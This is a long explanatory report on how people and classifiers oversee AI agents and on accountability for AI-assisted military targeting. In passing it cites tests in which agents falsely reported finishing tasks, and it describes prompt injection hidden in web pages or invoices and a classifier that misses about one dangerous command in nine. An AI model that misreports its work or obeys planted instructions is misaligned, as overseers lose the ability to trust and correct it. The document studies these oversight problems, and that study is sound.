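Hyrax, a software vendor, relays on its blog the results of a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked roughly 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

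Adding human approval to the classifier would not have helped much. If the person and the classifier made mistakes independently, together they would have let through nine or ten of every 100 dangerous commands, compared with 11 for the classifier alone.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier's review the default for its individual and team plans, though customers on its Enterprise plan have to switch it on. The company has a commercial interest in this result. It says that business users who adopt automatic review submit about 25 per cent more code changes, because the agent does not keep stopping to ask. But the programmer Simon Willison, who has no such interest, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got past the classifier. He worries more about prompt injection, in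 which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a web page or, for a bank's agent, an invoice.

Replacing the approver with a classifier also changes who can answer for a mistake. A developer who has clicked through 50 requests can at least be questioned about the fifty-first, although he may have little to say, whereas nobody can usefully question a classifier. To satisfy the tracing condition, someone has to know that the classifier lets through about one dangerous command in nine, and accept responsibility for running the agent anyway.

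People seem more interested in an agent's overall plan than in each step it takes. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, so the figure does not prove that they would spot a dangerous one. Still, a plan gives them a real choice, unlike the hundredth request to run a routine command.

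### How people supervise agents at work

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually and interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. New users interrupt 5 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and more experienced users about 9 per cent.

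Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of control without a count of the mistakes nobody interrupted. Users who have switched off approvals can stop a command only by interrupting it, so interruptions might rise even if nobody watched more closely. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Many of these interruptions probably had more to do with getting the job done than with preventing harm.

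An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions can direct a person's attention to the right place, but not to an error the model has not detected, such as a misread decimal point.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent that one of its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, which are harder to supervise step by step. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

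Anthropic was measuring its own products and used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. It acknowledges that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the output before they release it, and finance made up no more than a few per cent. Some agents appeared to retrieve patients' records or trade cryptocurrency, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

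Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, but should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its later test of dangerous commands supports the advice against requiring approval for every action, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells agents. The advice to focus on monitoring and intervention needs better evidence, because neither set of figures shows how often people who monitor an agent stop a harmful action in time.

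### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, had already drawn a harsher conclusion from research on systems that only recommend. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
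2. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong.
3. So the oversight leaves much of the risk in place while making the algorithm look acceptable.
4. It also lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability, because the overseer is there to take the blame.

The fourth step describes a moral crumple zone. The third is more original, and a hypothetical example shows why it matters. A hospital would never run an agent unsupervised, but agrees to use it if a nurse approves each action. In a year, the agent proposes 100 dangerous actions and the nurse stops 14, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. She has prevented 14 harmful actions compared with running the agent unsupervised. But without the approval rule, the hospital would not have used the agent at all, so the rule has led to the other 86 harmful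 actions.

Green would move the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

People do sometimes catch errors. Utah's reviewing physicians, for example, disagreed with about one proposed renewal in eleven. Green's second step therefore depends on the task and on the conditions in which people work. He could accept that, since he asks for evidence about the particular arrangement, which an agency should be able to provide if its overseers do catch errors.

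Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast, or treat someone with the dignity that a serious decision calls for. A patient might reasonably want a doctor to tell her that she cannot have a treatment, even if the doctor is no better than the software at deciding. But these other reasons justify a rule requiring human involvement only if they were the rule's purpose, so they do not help a hospital that promised its patients the doctor would catch mistakes.

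Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, agrees that human overseers are unreliable but does not think this makes oversight pointless. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he compares overseers to public office-holders. Democracies do not assume that office-holders are wise, so they limit their terms, make them give reasons and divide decisions among several people. Laux would build similar distrust into the oversight of AI. Like Green, he makes the institution responsible for whether oversight works, but Green's test, which the agency can fail, comes before anyone uses the system.

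### Deciding beforehand what the agent may do

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, including Laux, 2026) argues that oversight during the work faces a dilemma. There is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every action, but if the person only reviews patterns afterwards, the harm may already have happened. The paper proposes that oversight should take place mainly before the agent acts.

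Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings. Before it starts, she writes what they call a normative agenda. This sets out the agent's purposes, such as answering routine messages, and the limits on its authority, such as which files it may send. It also lists what the agent should consider when the rules don't cover a case, including her duty to her students. Finally, it specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, so she still approves some decisions but chooses in advance which cases need her approval.

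After the agent has worked for a while, the person overseeing it inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She may realise that she cares about something she never wrote down. For this to work, the software has to represent her reasons, not only a list of fixed rules. It also has to keep records that she can realistically read and apply her changes before it does much more work.

Baum and colleagues connect this with the tracking condition by distinguishing near reasons from distant ones. A self-driving car may respond to near reasons by braking whenever it should, but still drive in a hurry when its owner's plan was to get home safely. A person who approves individual actions deals mainly with near reasons. The agenda is meant to make the agent respond to distant reasons too.

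The proposal also divides responsibility when something goes wrong. If the person overseeing the software wrote a careless agenda or skipped the inspections, she may deserve blame. If the agenda was reasonable but the software did not follow it, the provider has to answer for the failure. If everyone did their job and harm still occurred, she owes an explanation without being at fault, as in Kiener's theory of strict answerability.

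### Acceptable steps with a harmful sum

Approval of individual actions is weakest when each action is acceptable but their combined effect is not. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent declines meetings for a group leader with good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week they receive most of the refusals. The group leader would never have agreed to that, although no single refusal would have caught her attention.

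The bank's agent can produce a similar result with money. The customer has £20,000 in savings that she can withdraw at any time. Once a week, the agent moves £3,000 into an account that pays more interest but locks the money away for a year. Each time, it checks that she can pay the coming month's bills. After six weeks, £18,000 is locked away and she has £2,000 available when a £7,000 tax bill arrives. Anyone approving a single transfer would have seen an ordinary payment, within the limit, to an account with a good rate.

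An agenda could have prevented this by setting a minimum total, such as £8,000, that she had to keep within reach. The agent would then have stopped before the fifth transfer, because that transfer would have left her with £5,000. Baum and colleagues include signs of gradual drift among the things that should make an agent stop and ask. But somebody has to think of the right total to watch. Nobody at the bank had thought about cancelled insurance, and they could easily miss this too.

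If nobody thinks of the rule, limiting the harm depends on when someone inspects what the agent has done. A customer who inspects the account after four weeks still has £8,000 and can pay the tax, but one who waits until the sixth week cannot. Inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to catch the harm before it becomes serious and hard to undo. A weekly inspection is probably enough for the students, because the group leader can apologise and find new times. If the agent has sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, any inspection afterwards is too late.

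So irreversible actions still need approval beforehand, or a limit that the agent cannot cross. There may be few enough of them for people to review each one properly. If Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 per cent held for a particular agent, an approver would see eight requests in every thousand actions and could take time over each. But the estimate counts single actions, and a classifier might pass all six transfers as routine even though each is hard to reverse for a year.

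Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can give an illusion of control, because an organisation may write one, hold regular inspections and file the records without changing anything the agent does. Their framework makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it, so Green's demand for evidence applies here too. They also cite tests in which agents falsely reported that they had finished tasks, which would mislead anyone who inspected only the agents' reports. In their view, current agents do not seem to meet the technical requirements for such oversight. Where a high-risk use needs it and the software cannot support it, they say organisations should wait.

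The theory covers one person supervising one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say it does not yet extend to several people who share the job or to an institution. That is a serious gap for defence, health and finance. At the bank, the customer states the purpose, a product team sets the transfer limit and a compliance officer decides what triggers a warning. Each choice may be sensible, yet nobody may have considered how much of the customer's money the agent could lock away in six weeks. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the combined effect of these choices and accepts responsibility for it, and the bank has to give that person the power to change them.

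## Command responsibility for AI-assisted use of force

Armies already expect one person to oversee everything a unit does. Command authority is a commander's lawful power to decide, order and stop military action, and courts can imprison commanders who misuse it. But the law was developed for commanders who give orders to people. When an AI agent proposes a target and the strike kills the wrong people, a court has to decide whether the commander used a faulty weapon, failed to control a subordinate, or made a mistake that is not a crime.

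### Orders, subordinates and the state

Suppose an AI agent planning a strike on a radar site uses a map too old to show a clinic that has opened next door. The commander approves the agent's first option, and the strike kills twelve patients.

A prosecutor would begin with the commander's own order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), anyone who orders a war crime is guilty of it, but usually only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A commander who believed there was no clinic did not intend to attack one. Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who had heard the map was out of date and did not care might be guilty on that standard, but negligence alone would not be enough.

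Agents make a commander's knowledge harder to assess, because he may know how often an agent is wrong without knowing when. Suppose an agent marks a civilian building as military in one proposal out of 100, and a commander approves 500 proposals without any other check. He can expect about five wrongful strikes and is almost certain to order at least one. But for each strike, he can truthfully say that the target was very probably lawful. Criminal courts usually judge one attack at a time, so his knowledge that some strikes would be wrongful might not be enough to convict him.

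Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under them that they failed to prevent or punish, even if they did not order those crimes. Prosecutors can allege it alongside a commander's own part in the same crimes. In March 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The warrants cover both their alleged part in the strikes and their alleged failure to control their forces.

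The state is separately responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and owes reparation if they break the law of war. It could hardly avoid this responsibility by blaming an agent that its own forces were running. Not every mistake is a breach of that law. However, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and a state that gave its commanders an agent with old maps may have broken that rule even if the commanders could not have known the maps were out of date.

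The patients' families have difficulty finding a court to hear their claims. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it also held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

### Whether an agent can be a subordinate in law

To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

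1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The commander knew that they were committing it or about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.
4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

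At the ICC, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. An AI agent cannot commit a war crime, because the court can try only human beings and the crime requires a guilty mind. If no person under the commander committed a crime either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish, and the case fails. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has a slightly broader rule about "breaches" by subordinates. A prosecutor might argue that an agent can breach the law of war without a guilty mind, but the drafters were plainly thinking of soldiers.

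Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. In one respect, commanders may have more of it over AI agents than over soldiers, because they can switch off every copy of an agent at once. But they cannot punish an agent, and sometimes they cannot really control it, because a vendor may update the model overnight or an ally may own it.

The rule about knowledge would suit AI agents rather well, because whether a commander "should have known" depends on what test results, warnings and earlier mistakes would have told a reasonable officer. This is a lower standard than intent, so it matters whether the law treats the agent as a subordinate or a weapon. A commander who carelessly supervises soldiers while they commit crimes can go to prison under Article 28, but one who carelessly uses a weapon usually has not committed a war crime. National military law can fill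 part of this gap. American service members, for example, can face a court martial for neglecting their duties.

The third element depends on what the commander could do. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of failing to control the militia he had sent to the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not allowed enough for the limits on a commander who was in another country. A commander could similarly argue that he had no means of inspecting a model. But he could usually have stopped using it, unless his superiors had ordered him to continue.

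The doctrine clearly applies when a person uses the agent to commit a crime. For example, if an operator changes the target description to cover every adult man in a district, the operator is the criminal, and a commander who should have noticed and did nothing can be held responsible under Article 28.

### Subordinate or weapon

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates and own every risk that results. Nichols is a US Air Force cyber officer who also runs dozens of agents as a hobby to find underpriced computer hardware. In his view, agents can act as subordinates because they can carry out a commander's intent even when cut off from the commander, whereas a tool waits for someone to use it.

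Nichols does not think that agents can share the blame. They can pass tasks down a chain as soldiers do, but the commander takes on the share of accountability that a human subordinate would have borne. He says the aim is to prevent anyone from escaping accountability by blaming their agents.

This makes the commander responsible for a lot, including whether an agent was fit for the task. He points out that one of Anthropic's models solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model could do. He would therefore have commanders qualify agents for each task, and would give units control of the models they use. He also warns that agents running the same model can all fail together, whereas one soldier's poor performance does not affect a thousand others.

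The comparison between an AI agent and a human subordinate is weakest on refusing orders. Soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, which gives some protection against a bad commander. Nichols removes vendors' built-in refusals from his own agents, and suggests that Pentagon engineers could do the same before training models on the law of war and testing them again. A military model that refused every question about weapons would be useless, but an agent that can no longer refuse is less independent than the word "subordinate" suggests.

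By contrast, *Command authority will remain paramount* (Jauhri, 2026) reports that Shinghal, the Indian general who said that AI cannot give a commander a moral buffer, told a summit in February that an AI-enabled system "is not software; it is a weapon". He asked whether armies trial such systems as rigorously as other new weapons, including in contested conditions, before relying on them. Treating the system as a weapon extends responsibility to the people who test and approve it, who can reject it before anyone is hurt. The comparison's weakness is that an agent, unlike a rifle, may change after passing its trials, because the vendor may replace its model several times within a year.

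An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes a third approach for systems that a unit did not build and cannot fully inspect. The unit would treat the system as a black box and control only what it may do, against which targets and with how much human involvement.

| How the commander treats the agent | What the commander mainly answers for | What others mainly answer for |
|---|---|---|
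| As a subordinate | Everything it does, including tasks no person wrote | Certifying that the model is fit for its mission |
| As a weapon | Choosing a lawful target and staying within tested limits | Faults that the trials should have found |
| As a black box | The limits on its authority | How it works inside |

In the clinic case, Nichols would start with the commander. Shinghal's comparison would lead investigators to whoever approved the agent without checking how it handled old maps. Under the black-box approach, they would ask why the agent had authority to propose targets in a town without a fresh check of nearby buildings.

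An army could treat an agent as both a weapon and a subordinate when reviewing the same strike. For criminal liability, treating it as a weapon fits existing law better, since neither a weapon nor an agent can commit a crime. Treating it as a subordinate is more useful for internal discipline, where an army can set stricter duties for its officers. If commanders are responsible for every risk but cannot choose or inspect the model, they become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Nichols partly avoids this by giving each of his proposed trial units ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. He would also start with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force, so his proposal does not extend to a strike on a radar site.

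### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances. Commanders and operators can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and in line with the law of war. They do not have to approve each attack.

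The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, subject to review. Senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Tests must show that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request an operator's input. If the weapon starts to operate differently, for example because it has learned from new data, the Pentagon must test it again.

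These rules at least identify officials who can answer for allowing a weapon into service. They help less in judging a particular commander, because "appropriate" sets no minimum. They also exclude cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent that only ranks targets probably falls outside the directive, although its mistakes can kill just as many people. On Shinghal's view, it would have to pass the same trials as a missile.

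The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The White House wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Nichols takes "respect" to imply a choice between following a rule and breaking it, which only a subordinate could have, but the phrase could just as easily mean that the software must stay within its permissions. The memorandum also says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but in a passage about privacy and civil liberties, not strikes.

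The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems and that relying on AI calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

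The official described current practice and the chapter described a possible future, so both may be accurate. But the newest public version of the rules dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot look up the current rules to check whether a commander followed them.

The people in charge may also change. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the project on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since issued a memo with near-term deadlines. Hegseth wants the command to have buying powers like those of Special Operations Command, and a Senate committee has proposed a similar command with weaker buying powers. A four-star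 officer who both bought and commanded autonomous systems would find it hard to blame another department for their faults, but would also have a reason to play down faults in systems the command had chosen.

### The standard Australian commanders lack

Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires the use of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. The policy repeats Australia's duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to review the legality of every new weapon. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, calls this the right policy but points out that it does not set out what a commander should do when an AI recommendation appears on the screen.

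The article describes an Australian commander who receives a target from an ally's model at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has never met the intelligence staff who prepared the target and has ninety seconds to decide. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

Australia could adopt one of several standards. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgment, the United Kingdom "appropriate human oversight", and NATO appropriate "judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control. *The Cove* argues that the same law underlies all these standards, but that they imply different procedures, training and records. Australia has not chosen between them in published doctrine, so in practice its commanders work to whatever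 standard an ally has built into the tool they are using.

The article describes all of this as command responsibility and cites the articles of Additional Protocol I on subordinates' breaches. Strictly, though, an officer who authorises a strike is responsible for their own order. The lack of a standard is a problem in either case, because negligence and Article 28 of the Rome Statute both depend on what a reasonable commander would have done. Without an agreed procedure, commanders have little evidence to show an inquiry that they were careful, and they can excuse carelessness by saying that nobody had set a better procedure.

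Units could start writing procedures themselves, and the article suggests five:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and where the data came from, and the commander repeats each item.
- Staff flag targets from models with unknown, partner-provided or recently changed data, which leads to more paperwork and a later review.
- A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
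- The legal officer asks set questions, such as whether the target would look lawful without the AI.
- After a strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made.

The legal officer's question is probably the most valuable, because it requires evidence from a source other than the agent. Repeating a confidence score does not show whether the score is right. The article also raises the question of whether Defence should repeat its legal review whenever a vendor updates or replaces a model. Repeating the review would answer the main objection to treating an agent like a rifle, but frequent updates could make it expensive. The procedures are proposals for units to try, and no results are available yet.

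### What the UN talks settled

A treaty could give every army the same minimum standard. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. CCW states decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the plan.

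On 21 November the states settled for the two-year mandate, under which the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

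A month earlier, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. They could pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997, but the countries that make many of the weapons probably wouldn't join. Ukraine supported or was at least open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon.

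### Drones that lose contact with their operators

The law of command responsibility may already face its hardest cases in Ukraine. *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), an article on the Hungarian site Qubit that relays the Guardian's reporting, describes drones in the war with a "last-mile" capability. AI takes over the steering for the final approach, so the drone can still hit its target if jamming cuts the operator's signal.

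It is much less certain whether drones there have also chosen their own targets. Activists say armed forces have deployed drones able to strike independently in a few instances in conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in an attack. A report that a drone struck without a link to its operator therefore does not prove that the drone selected the target, since a person may have selected it before the link failed.

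Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance after losing contact with its operator. If the operator had already picked out that vehicle, the operator chose the target, as with a guided missile. The operator is guilty of a war crime if they knew it was an ambulance, and probably not if they had good reason to think it was an army truck.

Suppose instead that the operator had sent the drone to search five kilometres of road and attack anything that looked like a military vehicle. In that case, nobody would have chosen the ambulance as a target. If the unit knew that the road led to a hospital, the order to search it may have been unlawful. If nobody had reason to expect ambulances there, perhaps no individual is guilty, which is close to what Sparrow feared. The state might still owe reparation if it had tested the drone's recognition software poorly.

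Each mistake weakens the commander's defence. Once drones have hit three ambulances, he can no longer say that he had no reason to expect a fourth strike. Article 28 still does not apply, because no subordinate has committed a crime, but sending out another drone with the same settings could amount to recklessness. Repeated use therefore closes much of the accountability gap, but too late to protect the people in the first three ambulances.

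The ICC can try Russians for crimes in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. Ukraine joined in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The United States, India and Israel have not joined. In many cases, therefore, only a commander's own military can realistically hold them to account.

### Who can investigate a strike

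A case from before AI agents shows why that forum matters. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing he belonged to Islamic State. It at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists traced the victims. The US Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. Nobody was punished, and the Pentagon offered the family payments that it did not consider legally owed.

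People made every decision in that case, yet no commander faced trial for his orders or for his subordinates' actions, and the state paid voluntarily. Officials therefore cannot attribute all such outcomes to machines. But the inspector general could at least ask the people involved what they had seen and why they had misread it.

When an agent has searched for targets, investigators also need its logs, the options it discarded and the model version that was running. If a drone loses contact before it strikes, there may be no video of the last seconds and little left of the drone. Investigators then depend on what the unit saved before launch, such as the search area and the target description.

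American investigators already have a much larger case than Kabul. Earlier this year the Pentagon announced an inquiry into a strike on an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reports. Whatever part software played, someone has to find out how the school came to be hit and who had checked the target. Nichols would require his trial units to preserve model versions, mission orders, the tasks assigned to agents and every human intervention. Any force that uses agents to select targets needs the same rule, because a vendor may have replaced the model by the time an investigator asks to rerun it.

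## Keeping command authority when AI shortens the time to decide

A full record of a strike also includes how long the commander considered the target before approving it. AI can shorten that time by speeding up the work before the decision, which brings more targets to the same commander. A commander who receives 300 targets a day instead of three can still refuse any of them, but has far less time to find a reason to. Armies can protect that time, but doing so requires staff and lets some targets escape.

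### Where AI saves time

After detecting a target, a military staff has to identify it, check it against other intelligence, match it with a weapon, take legal advice and obtain a commander's approval before striking. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Defense One (2026) relays a Washington Post report that AI tools also helped assess the damage afterwards.

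In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

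A commander can be in charge of every decision and still have no say over which developments the agents show them. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that software that ranks and filters information partly settles a decision before anyone makes it. Authority then moves to the people who design the system and authorise its use, and it becomes less clear who is responsible for the result.

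The Pentagon promised to test Agent Network rigorously but published no results at the launch. The nearest public evidence comes from a trial that a unit from Nellis Air Force Base hosted in Las Vegas in autumn 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team brought AI tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

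The comparison was rather unfair to the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The planners also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data, while the company behind the 97 per cent figure had reformatted all the briefing material for its software to read. Producing plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process, and the colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. According to Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools in an earlier trial produced ten plans in about eight seconds, but some would not have worked.

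The 97 per cent figure also measures only whether plans are viable, which War on the Rocks explains essentially means that they could work with the available fuel and forces. A plan to bomb a school that the database lists as a barracks could count as viable.

Saving 18 minutes on a plan need not reduce the time for review. The commander could spend those minutes checking the target, or the staff could use them to plan more strikes. In the earlier trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University. That is about 300 solutions per problem. Reviewing them for one minute each would take a commander about five hours per problem, so in practice someone has to decide beforehand which few the commander will see.

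### A thousand targets in a day

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person approving every target, working all 24 hours, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

Nobody has published how long the reviews took. Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes, enough to read the evidence, look at a recent image and put a question to a lawyer. A thousand reviews in a day would then take 250 hours, which would require 11 approvers on duty at all times, or 33 in total if each works an eight-hour shift.

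| Assumed review of each target | Total work | Approvers at all times | Approvers over three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 11 | 33 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 hours | 42 | 126 |

Even the number of officers in the last row is modest for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. But officers with the right training and authority are scarce, and most campaigns do not need that many after the first week.

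The real workload probably differed in two ways. The staff had several days, not one, to assess and approve the targets. Over four days, 250 hours of review needs only three approvers on duty at all times. But each target passed through several kinds of reviewer, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If there were five 15-minute stages, the staff would need 15 people on duty throughout.

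Queues can also form when there are enough approvers for the average workload. Eleven approvers can review 44 targets an hour, and on average about 42 arrive. If 60 arrive in one hour, 16 have to wait, and at the usual rate the approvers need about seven hours to catch up. During that time they will be under pressure to hurry.

In Ukraine, an AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That is one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to use munitions on. Because munitions are scarce, they do not have to review every target. But attack drones can now cost as little as $400, and as munitions become less scarce, people will have to make decisions about more of the targets.

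### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The case shows how an error can get through many reviews, but AI's role is less certain than many headlines suggest.

The best-supported finding is that the Americans' information was out of date. The school building stood inside the Guards' compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times. The school had its own website. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but used a tool that had no link to the official target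 database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

The wider campaign used AI to choose targets. The admiral in charge of Central Command said that AI systems helped personnel process information while people made the final decisions, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

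Accounts of AI's role in this strike come mostly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company built tools to look for such faults.

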